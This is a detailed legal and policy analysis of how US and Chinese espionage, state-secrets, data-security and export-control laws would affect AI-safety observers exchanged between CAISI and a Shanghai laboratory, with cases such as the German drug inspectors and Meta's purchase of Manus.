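Changing the test would usually be easier than lifting these obstacles. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires the Energy Department to declassify Restricted Data that it can publish without undue risk, and other agencies can declassify summaries of their own work. CAISI could also write unclassified questions of similar difficulty and run them while the observer watches. The observer would see how the staff work, but would have to trust the staff's claim that the two sets of questions were equally hard.

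### Vetting foreign staff at AI companies

AI companies face a milder version of this problem with their own employees. The Information reported that officials had considered barring foreign staff at American laboratories from the most advanced models before companies objected. Trump instead told defence, energy and intelligence officials in NSPM-11 to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, by early October 2026, to protect the companies' technology. The memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one possible form of help, but does not specify how the vetting would work or set rules for foreign employees.

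Khawam and Schnabel suggest how it might in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). They point out that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, so a general ban would send many of the best people to competitors. They would match the depth of vetting to the harm a person's access could cause:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government restriction lists.
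- People who query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber evaluations would face a review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries, a test they borrow from the rules on defence exports. It looks at regular travel, continuing contact with a government's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties.
- The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would have the strictest review, which would also consider foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, as the government's own clearance reviews do.

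The government's help would be valuable partly because of state law. In California, an employer who buys an investigative report on an employee must disclose the inquiry and let the employee request a copy. These requirements could expose a counterintelligence investigation. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive findings to itself and give the company only a recommendation.

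This plan seems sensible for an engineer who was born in Shanghai and has worked in California for ten years, because it gives more weight to the engineer's conduct and contacts than to their passport. It would not remove every restriction. Chinese citizens might still need export licences for controlled technology, and Khawam and Schnabel expect that companies would keep some of them out of weapons evaluations.

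An observer from Beijing would fail the contacts review completely, because the observer stays in contact with Chinese officials, depends on China for a salary and intends to return there. Like NIST's reviews of its guests, the contacts review is meant to find ties that might be hidden, but the observer's ties are an open part of the job.

A background check could still help American officials find out whether the evaluator is really an intelligence officer sent to recruit CAISI's staff. They could look for published work, speak to former colleagues abroad and compare the person's career with what China has declared. A clean result would lower the risk of secret activity, but it wouldn't make it safer to show the evaluator a log containing dangerous information.

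The other parts of a technology control plan, such as access limits and logs of model use, would suit an observer better. The logs would also protect an honest observer against a false accusation.

The American observer in Shanghai raises the reverse problem, because a NIST evaluator who has taken part in classified tests will remember some of the questions, and Chinese colleagues may ask about them, innocently or not. The 1995 order requires people with clearances to report anyone who seeks unauthorised access to classified information. NIST might prefer to send someone who has never seen a classified test, but that person would be less able to notice what a Chinese institute had left out of its own tests.

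### Acting as an agent of a foreign government

Section 951 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General. The maximum sentence is ten years. An agent is someone who agrees to operate under a foreign government's direction or control, and prosecutors don't have to prove the person took any secrets. An observer who follows instructions from a ministry in Beijing closely fits this definition.

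But Congress excluded accredited diplomats and any "officially and publicly acknowledged and sponsored" official or representative of a foreign government. Under the Justice Department's regulations, the exclusion covers a visitor sponsored by a foreign government if an American agency knows the visitor's status and has authorised the visit. A declared observer at CAISI would meet that test.

The exception would be less secure if the two governments kept the posting quiet to avoid criticism in Congress, because a prosecutor could question whether a secret arrangement counts as public acknowledgement. The observer can remove the doubt by notifying the Attorney General before starting work. The exception for an official's employees does not cover US citizens, so an American interpreter who agreed to work under the observer's direction might have to notify the Attorney General separately.

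The better-known Foreign Agents Registration Act mainly concerns people who try to influence American policy or opinion for a foreign principal. It also exempts foreign officials whose names and duties are on record with the State Department, as long as they keep to those duties. An observer who began lobbying Congress about AI policy could lose the exemption.

Neither exemption permits espionage. An acknowledged official who steals a classified file commits the same crime as anyone else, though one with diplomatic immunity could escape trial. The agreement would have to settle whether the observer has that immunity. The host would probably resist granting it, because expulsion would then be its main remedy.

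### The Justice Department's data rule

Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule (28 CFR Part 202) has restricted transactions that give China and five other "countries of concern" access to Americans' sensitive personal data. The rule covers data such as health records, genetic information and precise location above set quantities (for health records, data on more than 10,000 Americans). It covers some data about government personnel and sites in any quantity.

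Very little in an AI evaluation would reach these thresholds. Test plans don't contain medical histories, and the logs of a hacking exercise come mostly from a practice network. The risk is greater if CAISI tests a model with real user conversations or checks whether a model can find the home addresses of federal employees.

The rule also applies to certain kinds of transaction, namely data brokerage (sales and similar commercial transactions) and vendor, employment and investment agreements. A government that lets an observer read logs without payment isn't obviously doing any of these. Even if it were, the rule exempts official US government business carried out by government employees, grantees or contractors, as well as transactions under an agreement with the government. CAISI staff who show the observer a log as part of an approved programme should therefore be exempt, and a developer's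 engineer may be too if the developer's agreement with CAISI covers the briefing.

Another exemption covers data transactions that federal law or certain international agreements require or authorise. A new observer agreement might not qualify, so it would be wise to ask the Justice Department, which can issue an advisory opinion or a licence. CAISI could also remove personal data from the logs before sharing them, since an observer rarely needs a real person's name to judge whether a test was serious.

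## China's counter-espionage and state-secrets laws

An American observer who takes notes at a Shanghai laboratory and sends them to Washington may be committing espionage under Chinese law. That depends mostly on whether someone in China had the authority to give the observer the information, and an invitation from the laboratory is not enough to establish this. Chinese secrecy law has a procedure for sharing state secrets with foreigners, which could probably cover an observer. The Counter-Espionage Law also protects a much wider class of sensitive material but has no procedure for sharing it.

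### The definition of espionage

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, revised the Counter-Espionage Law on 26 April 2023, with effect from 1 July. Article 4 of the congress's official English text, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), lists several kinds of espionage, two of which matter to an observer.

One form of espionage is accepting a task from an espionage organisation or its agent, and the article does not require the task to be harmful. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence agency, decides which foreign bodies are espionage organisations. NIST is unlikely to be one, but the NSA almost certainly is. If an NSA analyst asked the observer to find out which chips the Shanghai laboratory uses, and the observer agreed, that could be espionage even if the answer were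 on the laboratory's website. The US government would have to make sure that no intelligence agency gives the observer instructions.

The other applies to any foreign organisation or person, including NIST. It covers anyone who steals, spies out, buys or illegally provides state secrets or intelligence, or any other documents, data or objects that bear on China's national security or interests. The official translation puts "illegally" before both buying and providing, but in the Chinese text the word qualifies only "providing". A Chinese official who is authorised to give the observer a file does not provide it illegally. "Spying out" (*citan*, which also means prying) has no such qualifier, so an observer who keeps asking questions is at more risk than one who only reads what officials provide.

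The 2023 revision added the phrase about other documents and data to a part of the definition that had covered only state secrets and intelligence. The law firm Pillsbury reads the change as giving information on national security and interests the same protection that secrets already had. Hogan Lovells' *China amends the Anti-Espionage Law* (2023) notes that key terms are undefined, and American counter-intelligence officials made the same complaint in a public warning on 30 June 2023. But the translation site China Law Translate had called the revision "probably less consequential than some imagine", according to Vumetric's *US authorities warn on China's new counter-espionage law* (2023).

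The Criminal Law gives some support to that calmer view, because it was already very broad. Article 111 punishes anyone who steals, spies out, buys or illegally supplies state secrets or intelligence for a foreign body or person. The usual sentence is five to ten years, and serious cases can bring life imprisonment or, under a separate article, death. The revision did not add "other documents" to this offence, so in principle someone who passes on material that is neither a state secret nor intelligence faces only the administrative penalties in the Counter-Espionage Law.

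In practice the two categories differ little. The Supreme People's Court defined "intelligence" in 2001 as matters that concern national security and interests and that are not yet public or should not be made public. An unpublished evaluation of how well a Chinese model breaks into computer networks could easily fit that definition. The court also held that a missing secrecy stamp is no defence for someone who knew, or should have known, that the material bore on national security. An AI evaluator would find it hard to claim not to have known this about the results of a hacking test.

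### Powers over a suspect

Under Article 25 of the Counter-Espionage Law, state security officers on a counter-espionage assignment can inspect the electronic devices of "relevant" people and organisations if the head of a state security office at city level or above approves. The article doesn't require them to suspect the owner of a crime. They can also consult and take documents and data, and Article 32 obliges the people they question to answer truthfully.

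An inspection could also create a problem under American export law, because it could reveal any controlled technology on the observer's laptop to the Chinese government. NIST would do better to issue observers nearly empty laptops.

Officers can hold someone for questioning for up to eight hours, or 24 in complex cases. A provincial state security office can bar a suspect from leaving the country. The law sets no maximum length for this exit ban, and the authorities need not lift it until the reasons for it no longer apply.

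If a crime may have been committed, officials from the secrecy administration, which supervises state secrets, assess whether the material is a state secret or intelligence. The State Council's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), the regulations that implement the State Secrets Law, gives them 30 days, which they can extend by another 30. Time spent consulting experts doesn't count towards the limit. An observer on a six-month posting could therefore lose two months to this assessment. In national security cases, criminal investigators can hold a suspect for up to six months at a place they choose and restrict access to a lawyer.

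Espionage that falls short of a crime carries a warning, or up to 15 days' detention with a fine of up to 50,000 yuan. For larger illegal gains, the fine can reach five times those gains. The Ministry of State Security can also order a foreigner to leave, or deport them and bar them from returning for ten years. A person facing an administrative penalty can ask for a hearing, and can usually seek a review and then sue, but the ministry's decision to expel a foreigner is final.

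In a dispute over an American observer, both governments might prefer expulsion, since it ends the posting without a trial. Expulsion is not an option for the observer's Chinese colleagues. Anyone who knowingly provides a spy with information or premises faces the same administrative penalties as the spy, so a Chinese researcher who is unsure whether the observer's questions are proper has good reason to stop answering them.

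### Who decides what is secret

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter bearing on national security and interests that officials have classified through a legal procedure and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. The law sets three levels of secrecy and includes science and technology among its categories of secrets. China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *科学技术保密规定* (2015) extends the scientific category to plans, programmes and projects as well as results, so a test plan could be secret before anyone runs the test.

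The staff member handling a matter proposes a classification, and the head of the organisation or a designated colleague approves it. Central and provincial government bodies can use all three classification levels, while city-level bodies can use only the lower two. According to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), these bodies can delegate this power downwards, but they must do so in writing, and the recipient cannot pass it on.

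The Shanghai laboratory would need a delegation like this to classify its own original work, but not to hold secrets. If a ministry gives it a classified project, documents that summarise or elaborate on the secret parts automatically take the same classification. A laboratory without a delegation could therefore hold many secret documents, and its director couldn't declassify any of them for a visitor.

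An observer would also have trouble finding out in advance what is secret. Officials classify information using lists for each field, which specify what is secret, at what level, and who may know it. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), which sets the old and new Chinese texts side by side, shows that the authorities publish these lists only "within the relevant scope", which need not include the public. Secret documents should carry a mark, but some secret items can't be marked. If an organisation thinks something unlisted should be secret, it must protect the item at once and report it within ten working days. The secrecy administration then has ten more working days to decide, so the item's status can remain uncertain for up to four weeks.

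A collection of harmless facts can also become secret. The 2024 law requires organisations to tighten control of data that amount to a state secret once combined. An observer's job is to collect facts, and six months of notes on which teams share computers, who attends which meetings and when tests are postponed might reveal a classified project even if none of the notes refer to it directly.

The National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), however, directs officials to keep classification minimal and precise. The law allows discipline for classifying too little, and also for classifying too much if the consequences are serious. An official deciding what to show an American would probably still worry far more about classifying too little.

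### Work secrets

In 2024 China added an article on "work secrets" to its State Secrets Law. These are matters that an organisation produces or obtains in its work and that are not state secrets, but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. This definition could cover almost any awkward internal document, such as a memo admitting that a safety test was badly designed.

The term "work secrets" predates the revised law. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* traces it to the Civil Servant Law of 2005 and argues that the new article mainly binds government bodies, so it does not extend secrecy to the public or to ordinary companies. That seems right but incomplete, because the article's wording also covers other organisations that handle state secrets. These could well include a state-backed AI laboratory with one classified contract.

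Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* (2024) notes that the state secrets law left the details on work secrets to separate measures. The State Council then issued regulations instructing central government bodies to define work secrets in their own fields, so the ministry that supervises the host could decide whether test results are work secrets.

The penalties for leaking work secrets fall on the officials responsible, and the American observer would not break the State Secrets Law merely by hearing one. The observer could still be at risk under the Counter-Espionage Law, because a prosecutor or security officer could treat a memo containing work secrets as a document related to national security or interests. Because the host's staff had no authority to share the memo, it is easier to argue that they provided it illegally.

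### Whether the approval route could admit an observer

Under Article 37 of the State Secrets Law, organisations that provide state secrets to foreign bodies, or whose foreign staff need to know secrets for their work, should follow the relevant state rules. The 2010 version required approval from the responsible department of the State Council or of a provincial government, and a secrecy agreement with the recipient. The State Council's regulations now require a review, a secrecy agreement and supervision of how the recipient keeps the secrets, but neither the regulations nor the current law specifies who gives approval.

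The provision for foreign staff doesn't fit the observer well, because it covers people the Chinese organisation appoints or hires, and the observer works for NIST. Making the observer a nominal employee would not help much, because institutions that carry out secret work must generally staff it with Chinese citizens unless other state rules make an exception.

Providing secrets to a foreign body is a better fit, since the US government would be the real recipient. However, the required secrecy agreement, like its American equivalent, would ordinarily stop the observer from reporting home. To allow reporting, the agreement would have to name the US officials who may read the reports and bind the US government to protect them. Nothing in the published text prevents this. China would have to accept that it was disclosing a secret to the US government, just as the United States would have to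 accept disclosing one to China if it let a Chinese observer into a classified test.

Panjin Municipal Government's *对外提供涉密测绘成果管理办法* reproduces the national rules for giving foreigners classified maps and survey data, an example of how approval can work in another field. The Chinese partner must apply and show that the government has approved the joint activity, that the purpose is proper, and that the amount and precision of the data match that purpose. For activities approved by the central government, the Ministry of Natural Resources decides after consulting the military's surveyors. Provincial departments handle local activities.

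A similar rule for AI testing could name one ministry, require it to consult the military, and approve categories of documents for an observer's whole posting. No such rule appears to exist yet. The central government could write one without a new statute, because Article 37 leaves the procedure to state rules. The rule would cover only state secrets, so an observer would need separate protection for work secrets and other sensitive documents, and separate clearance for important data, whose export China's data laws restrict.

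### The observer's ordinary tasks

Reading a test plan is the safest task, provided the host has authority to share the plan and records that it shared it. If the plan belongs to a ministry's classified project, the host has to follow any limits the ministry set on giving more people access.

Taking notes is riskier than reading. Under the State Council's regulations, anyone who copies, extracts or quotes a secret document needs approval, and the copy also counts as a secret document. Observers could therefore be barred from taking their own notebooks home. An observer who holds such notes unlawfully can be detained for up to ten days, even if they never send the notes anywhere. One workable arrangement would be for the host to number the notebooks and review them at the end of each week, although the host would then know what the observer had noticed.

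Interviews come closest to "spying out" because the observer has to ask about things the documents leave out, such as whether a training team ever saw the test results. Southwest Jiaotong University's *对外科技交流保密提醒制度*, a set of rules on scientific exchange with foreigners, requires staff who hold secrets to report to their employer before taking part in an exchange, even inside China. The employer then reminds them of their duties and keeps a record. An observer who seeks a frank answer from a colleague over lunch would be asking them to skip this step. Scheduled interviews with an agreed list of topics are safer for both of them, but they give the host time to prepare the answers.

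Of the tasks, reporting to Washington most clearly fits the definition, because it provides information to a foreign body. The State Secrets Law bars people from taking secret material abroad without approval or sending it over the internet without approved protection, and it generally bars them from taking top-secret documents out of the country at all. Sending a report through the American embassy could keep Chinese officials from opening it, but would not make the disclosure lawful.

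### What an official invitation protects

An invitation shows that the observer did not enter by deceit and supports the argument that Chinese officials provided the information lawfully, but neither law makes it a defence in itself. A laboratory cannot approve the release of a ministry's secrets, and its director's opinion about what is harmless does not bind the Ministry of State Security.

The invitation also covers only what it mentions. If it lets the observer watch safety evaluations, and the observer then asks how many chips the laboratory has bought, a security officer could call the question spying. Yet it may be a reasonable question for an observer who is checking whether safety research is really safety research.

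If the observer were an accredited diplomat, the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations would bar China from arresting them. The Convention also includes among a diplomat's functions finding out about conditions in the host country "by all lawful means" and reporting home. However, China could still expel the observer, and the requirement that the means be lawful leaves open whether the observer had authority to gather the information. Immunity also would not protect the Chinese staff who answered the observer's questions.

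The best protection would be a written statement that lists what the observer may collect and specifies that reporting it to Washington is not illegal provision. Both the Ministry of State Security and the host's own ministry would need to approve it. German drug companies asked for a similar statement in 2024 on behalf of inspectors who had stopped going to China.

### The German medicines inspectors

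European inspectors visit Chinese drug factories to check that they meet EU manufacturing standards. Their situation is the closest to an AI observer's, since they are foreign officials who openly inspect a site, take notes and report home. *German pharmaceutical industry warns of possible drug shortages from China* (Paternoster, 2024) reports that by August 2024, four of Germany's 16 states had cancelled routine inspections because they could no longer guarantee their inspectors' safety. pharmaphorum's *Navigating new risks* puts the number at three.

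Both countries had strong reasons to keep the inspections going. Chinese factories need the certificates to sell in Europe, and a German industry association said that almost 90% of Germany's antibiotics came from China. Some certificates had already expired. This shared interest evidently did not reassure the inspectors, who themselves risked being jailed.

Little direct evidence supported their fear. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that China had not arrested any Western drug inspector for spying, though some inspectors were being refused documents. Germany's health ministry also played down the change, saying that the "unpredictable actions" of Chinese authorities had always carried some risk.

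The proposed remedy was a "Letter of Intent" in which Beijing would state that inspection data fall outside the Counter-Espionage Law. According to GMP Compliance's *Counter-Espionage Law*, a German manufacturers' association urged Chancellor Olaf Scholz to raise the problem on his visit to China in April 2024. The letter would be a political promise and could not change the statute, but it would make an arrest much more embarrassing for Beijing and give a local security office a clear reason to leave inspectors alone.

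### The cases against Mintz, Capvision and an Astellas employee

One of the three 2023 cases that most alarmed foreign businesses involved Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients. In March of that year, police raided its Beijing office and detained five Chinese employees. The authorities later fined the firm about $1.5 million for carrying out statistical surveys for foreigners without approval. Mintz said in March 2025 that all five had been released. The published penalty was not for espionage, but it is relevant to observers who plan to give laboratory staff a questionnaire.

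In May, state security officers raided several offices of Capvision, a consultancy that puts clients in touch with paid experts. State television accused the firm of helping foreign clients obtain sensitive information, and reported that one of its experts, a researcher at a state-owned company, had been sentenced to six years in prison for supplying secrets and intelligence abroad. Capvision promised to comply with national security rules. The observer's colleagues in Shanghai would surely remember that a Chinese insider went to prison for talking.

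In the third case, Chinese authorities detained a Japanese employee of the drug company Astellas in March 2023 as he was about to return to Japan. They formally arrested him that October, and in July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for espionage. The authorities published no detailed account of what he had done, so outsiders cannot judge whether he was a spy or a businessman punished for his contacts with officials.

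All three cases began before the revised law took effect on 1 July 2023, so they can't show the effect of the new wording. They suggest that the older laws were already enough to bring such cases, and that repealing the 2023 additions would not make an observer safe.

Beijing says the laws don't affect ordinary exchange. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that companies and people who act within the law have nothing to worry about, Paternoster reported. The cases don't disprove this, because none involved an official whom the Chinese government had invited. But they do show that the assurance is weak, because a visitor who cannot see the lists of secrets, or read the judgment against the last person convicted, has no good way to check whether they are acting within the law.

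In a later case, The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that China had stopped an employee of the US Commerce Department, NIST's parent department, from leaving the country. The State Department confirmed that he worked for the Patent and Trademark Office. He had gone to see family and had reportedly not disclosed his government job on his visa application. A declared observer would have disclosed that job, but NIST staff considering a posting would still know about the case.

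### Limits on Chinese AI researchers' travel

China also worries about what its own AI experts might reveal abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and describe afterwards what they did and whom they met. The next month The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, faced travel restrictions and had handed in their passports.

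These were press accounts of informal instructions, which can tighten or loosen without any published rule. The law, however, does restrict travel by people who hold state secrets. They need approval to leave China, and the authorities must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or seriously damage national interests. Travel stays restricted for a waiting period after someone leaves a secret post.

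China would therefore have trouble sending its best-informed evaluators to CAISI. It could send someone who has never held secrets, but that person may know too little about Chinese testing to make useful comparisons. The State Council's regulations require anyone who does hold secrets to have secrecy training before leaving and to report promptly on relevant matters while abroad, so CAISI should expect such a visitor to report on more than model evaluations.

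## China's data-security and technology-export laws

Even when Chinese officials let the American observer read a document in Shanghai, sending its contents to Washington may require further approval. Ordinary working notes should usually not need it, unless an official has told the laboratory that they contain important data. A log that explains how to make a weapon would probably need an export licence. Rules that China proposed in October 2026 would make a copy of a large unreleased model's weights the hardest of these to take out of the country.

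### Ordinary, important and core data

China's Data Security Law has been in force since September 2021. It defines data as any record of information "in electronic or other form" (*Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Stanford University's DigiChina, 2021). The definition therefore covers an observer's paper notebook as well as a log file.

The law grades data by the harm that leaking, altering or misusing them would cause. Core data, which face the strictest controls, concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, important parts of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Important data are the next grade. China's internet regulator defines them broadly as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over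 key tech* (2026). All other data are ordinary data.

Ministries and regional governments draw up their own catalogues of important data. In *PRC Data Security Law* (2021), the law firm Clifford Chance told companies that they had to work out for themselves whether they held any. An unpublished test of whether a Chinese model can break into a power grid seems likely to qualify, unlike a test of whether it is polite to customers.

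A laboratory that illegally sends important data abroad can be fined up to 1 million yuan, or 10 million (about $1.5 million) in serious cases. The authorities can also review any data handling that may affect national security. Their decision is final, so neither the laboratory nor NIST could appeal if a review stopped the observer's reports halfway through the posting.

### How the internet regulator approves a transfer

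Important data must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before leaving the country. The laboratory would apply through the CAC's provincial office and describe the data, the purpose and the recipient. The CAC also considers how the law in the recipient's country could affect the data. For example, Congress could try to demand the observer's reports from NIST, and the CAC might ask about that possibility.

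Remote access also counts as a transfer. If the laboratory gave NIST staff in Maryland a login to its server, everything they could open would count as sent abroad.

The CAC relaxed the system in March 2024. An organisation now has to submit data for assessment as important data only if the responsible department or region has told it, or announced publicly, that the data are important. The same rules exempt data that come from academic cooperation and contain no important data or personal information. The laboratory might argue that the observer's posting is academic cooperation, but the CAC could object that the observer's reports go to a government.

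The State Council put the notification rule into its Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, so the CAC can't withdraw it on its own. The regulations also require an organisation to assess the risk before it gives important data to anyone else, including someone inside China. The laboratory would therefore have to do this assessment before the observer opened a file containing important data, even if the file never left the building. The regulations cover electronic data on networks, so they would apply to the paper notebook only once someone typed it up.

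China's legislature amended the older Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, according to a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). The amendments, which took effect in January 2026, raised fines and added an article that supports AI research and calls for better monitoring of AI's risks. A laboratory could cite that article as a reason to welcome a safety evaluator, but the article doesn't exempt the evaluator from any legal requirement.

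Test logs can also contain personal information, such as real users' conversations with a model. The Personal Information Protection Law generally requires a legal basis for transferring such information abroad, often the person's separate consent, and some transfers need a standard contract with the foreign recipient. A US government agency would be very unlikely to sign that contract, because it requires the recipient to accept supervision by the Chinese regulator. Anonymising the logs would be a better option for the laboratory, because the law does not cover anonymised information.

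### Whether a safety institute is a law-enforcement body

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement institution without approval from the competent Chinese authority. The article covers every grade of data, so if NIST were such an institution, the laboratory would need approval to give it even trivial records.

NIST probably isn't a foreign judicial or law enforcement body under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, because it can't fine or prosecute a developer. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, discusses Article 36 as a blocking statute, a law that stops companies from automatically obeying a foreign government's demands. The observer would have no power to make demands and would read what the host had agreed to show.

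NIST could pass the observer's reports to BIS, which is also part of the Commerce Department. If the observer noticed that the Shanghai laboratory was training models on smuggled American chips, BIS's investigators would want to know. A Chinese official could then reasonably argue that the laboratory had given evidence to a law-enforcement body through an intermediary. The law does not define "law enforcement", which in Chinese usage includes the work of administrative agencies as well as the police.

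On 19 August 2026, China's Justice Ministry ruled that the EU had exercised improper jurisdiction over Chinese entities in its subsidy investigation of JD.com, an online retailer, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026). The ruling doesn't decide how Article 36 would apply to an invited observer, because the ministry acted under a different regulation and the EU was investigating without an invitation. But it makes a laboratory's lawyer less likely to rely on a narrow reading of the article.

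The safest course would be to get approval under Article 36 even if the law doesn't require it. The article does not name the competent authority, so the two governments would have to agree on one. They could also bar NIST from passing the reports to BIS or to prosecutors. American officials might find that hard to agree to, since NIST would have to keep quiet about a crime that BIS, which is part of the same department, is trying to stop.

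A laboratory that acted without the required approval would face a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million if the consequences were serious. The managers responsible would also face fines.

### China's deemed-export rule

The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, controls both the transfer of listed items out of China and their provision by a Chinese citizen or organisation to a foreigner, according to the English text in China Daily's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). Controlled items include technical data, so a Chinese researcher in Shanghai who explains a controlled technique to an American colleague is exporting it. Pillsbury's *China's Export Control Law Formally Enacted* (2020) compared this provision to the US deemed-export rule and warned that it could affect conversations between Chinese and foreign colleagues in the same organisation.

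The Chinese rule is wider than the American one in several ways. *Understanding China's Export Control Law*, by Canada's Trade Commissioner Service, points out that the rule applies to Chinese citizens wherever they are, so it would bind the Chinese observer in Maryland. Its text makes no exception for foreigners who live permanently in China, or for published information and fundamental research. It also does not define a "release". The State Council's 2024 regulation on dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) adds only that a transfer can happen through donation, exhibition, cooperation, assistance or other means, according to CSET's translation, *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026).

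So far, however, the rule has applied to little in AI. It covers items on a control list, which merges earlier Chinese lists of nuclear, missile, biological and chemical items. The additions for 2026 shown in China Briefing's *Dual-Use Items & Technology Import/Export License Catalogue* (2026) are mostly chemicals, metals, advanced materials and drones. A discussion of how to design a fair test is therefore probably not controlled, but a working method for growing a dangerous pathogen may be.

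The Commerce Ministry can quickly extend the controls beyond the list. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if it knows, should know or has been told by the authorities that the item could endanger national security, contribute to weapons of mass destruction or be used for terrorism. A notice from the authorities would work much like the American is-informed letter. With the State Council's approval, the ministry can also impose temporary controls for up to two years, or ban exports of an item to a particular country.

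On 5 August 2026 the ministry tightened controls on drone-related exports to the United States, according to another bulletin from the Shenzhen centre. The bulletin also described new State Council rules as extending the reach of export control. Both the Export Control Law and the Data Security Law let China retaliate against certain foreign restrictions. If an American letter cut off the Chinese observer at CAISI, Beijing would have legal grounds to consider doing the same in Shanghai.

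Article 38 of the 2024 regulation could apply to the observer even if nobody transfers any technology. It requires anyone in China who receives a foreign government's request for a visit or on-site inspection related to export controls to report it to the Commerce Ministry at once, and forbids them to accept without the ministry's consent. Checking safety tests is not an export-control inspection, but asking which American chips the laboratory uses comes close to one. A host that accepted an export-control inspection without consent could be fined up to 3 million yuan in a serious case. The host should get the ministry's consent to the whole posting before it starts.

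### The catalogue of restricted technologies

The Commerce Ministry and the Science and Technology Ministry keep a separate catalogue of technologies that China prohibits or restricts from export. Companies cannot export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The catalogue covers transfers out of China through trade, investment or technical cooperation. The observer could therefore read about a restricted technology in Shanghai without an export taking place, but sending a report about it to Washington would be an export. If the technology also has military uses, the ministries' 2023 announcement of the catalogue puts it under the export-control regime, whose wider rule about foreigners could apply even to the reading in Shanghai.

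China added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban the video app TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. A 2023 revision cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134. The law firm Han Kun (2024) thought this would help Chinese internet and AI companies expand abroad.

On 16 October 2026, the two ministries proposed 40 new entries, of which 23 concern AI. Under the draft, companies would need a licence to export the core technology of the largest or best models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis by a newsletter on Chinese technology, explains that core technology includes weights, key checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training), source code and architecture designs. A model would be covered if it met any one of three tests:

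- its developer used at least 10^26 computer operations to train it, the same threshold as the American control on weights that BIS deleted a month later;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, usage, training efficiency or safety.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was thought to meet the first test as of 20 October. Four met the second, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The third is the vaguest, since the draft names no ranking body and allows foreign ones. If a safety institute ranked a Chinese model among the ten safest in the world, that might bring the model under export control.

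The Straits Times describes the restriction more narrowly, as covering models that were trained on important data and also pass one of the size or ranking tests. If that reading is right, fewer models would need a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban some exports outright, including the core technology of models trained on "national key sensitive data" and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government affairs or key information infrastructure.

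The Commerce Ministry gave some of the same reasons American officials give for controlling models. Its spokesperson said that technology that lets AI write and modify malicious code on its own could help attackers reach critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry promised automatic licences, which companies get by registering, for open-source work, joint research that uses overseas resources and participation in international standard-setting. The observer's posting might qualify if the two institutes wrote a testing standard together, but it would be harder to present an inspection as joint research.

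Public comment on the draft ran until 15 November, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register any export of the 40 technologies beforehand, even if the transfer has already begun. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions. Exporters must state on the form who will use the technology, for what purpose, and its secrecy grade. The form also covers exports without a contract, which might include showing material to a foreign official.

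### The review of Meta's purchase of Manus

China had already shown in the Manus case that it would act on technology that had left the country. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, closed its offices in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta bought it that December for $2 billion to $3 billion. In January 2026, Commerce Ministry officials began asking whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore before the sale, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters could not verify (*China reviews Meta’s purchase of AI startup Manus, FT reports*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026). The ministry then opened a formal review.

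The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, eventually ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus after a security review. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). In August, Manus announced that it would be independent again and delete some user data (Stanciuc, 2026, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*).

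The final order was based on investment law, so it didn't settle whether Manus had broken export law. The October draft would make the export-law basis explicit by requiring companies to register before a listed technology passes to a foreign owner or controller. ChinaTalk interprets this as writing the Manus case into the rules.

The ministry's opening question also applies to an observer's posting, even though no company is being bought. Engineers who moved to Singapore took their knowledge with them, and an evaluator who spends six months in a laboratory will remember a good deal even if they leave their notes behind. Meta could at least cut its data links afterwards, but the US government can't forget a report it has read. China therefore has a strong reason to settle what the observer may take home before the posting begins.

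### The notebook, the log and the weights

The time an approval takes depends on what the observer wants to send:

| What leaves China | Approval | Who decides | Official time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook with only ordinary data | None under the data-grading rules | Nobody | None |
| Notebook or log with important data | Security assessment | CAC | About 57 working days, which the CAC can extend |
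| Log with a controlled dual-use technology | Dual-use export licence | Commerce Ministry | 45 working days, with exclusions |
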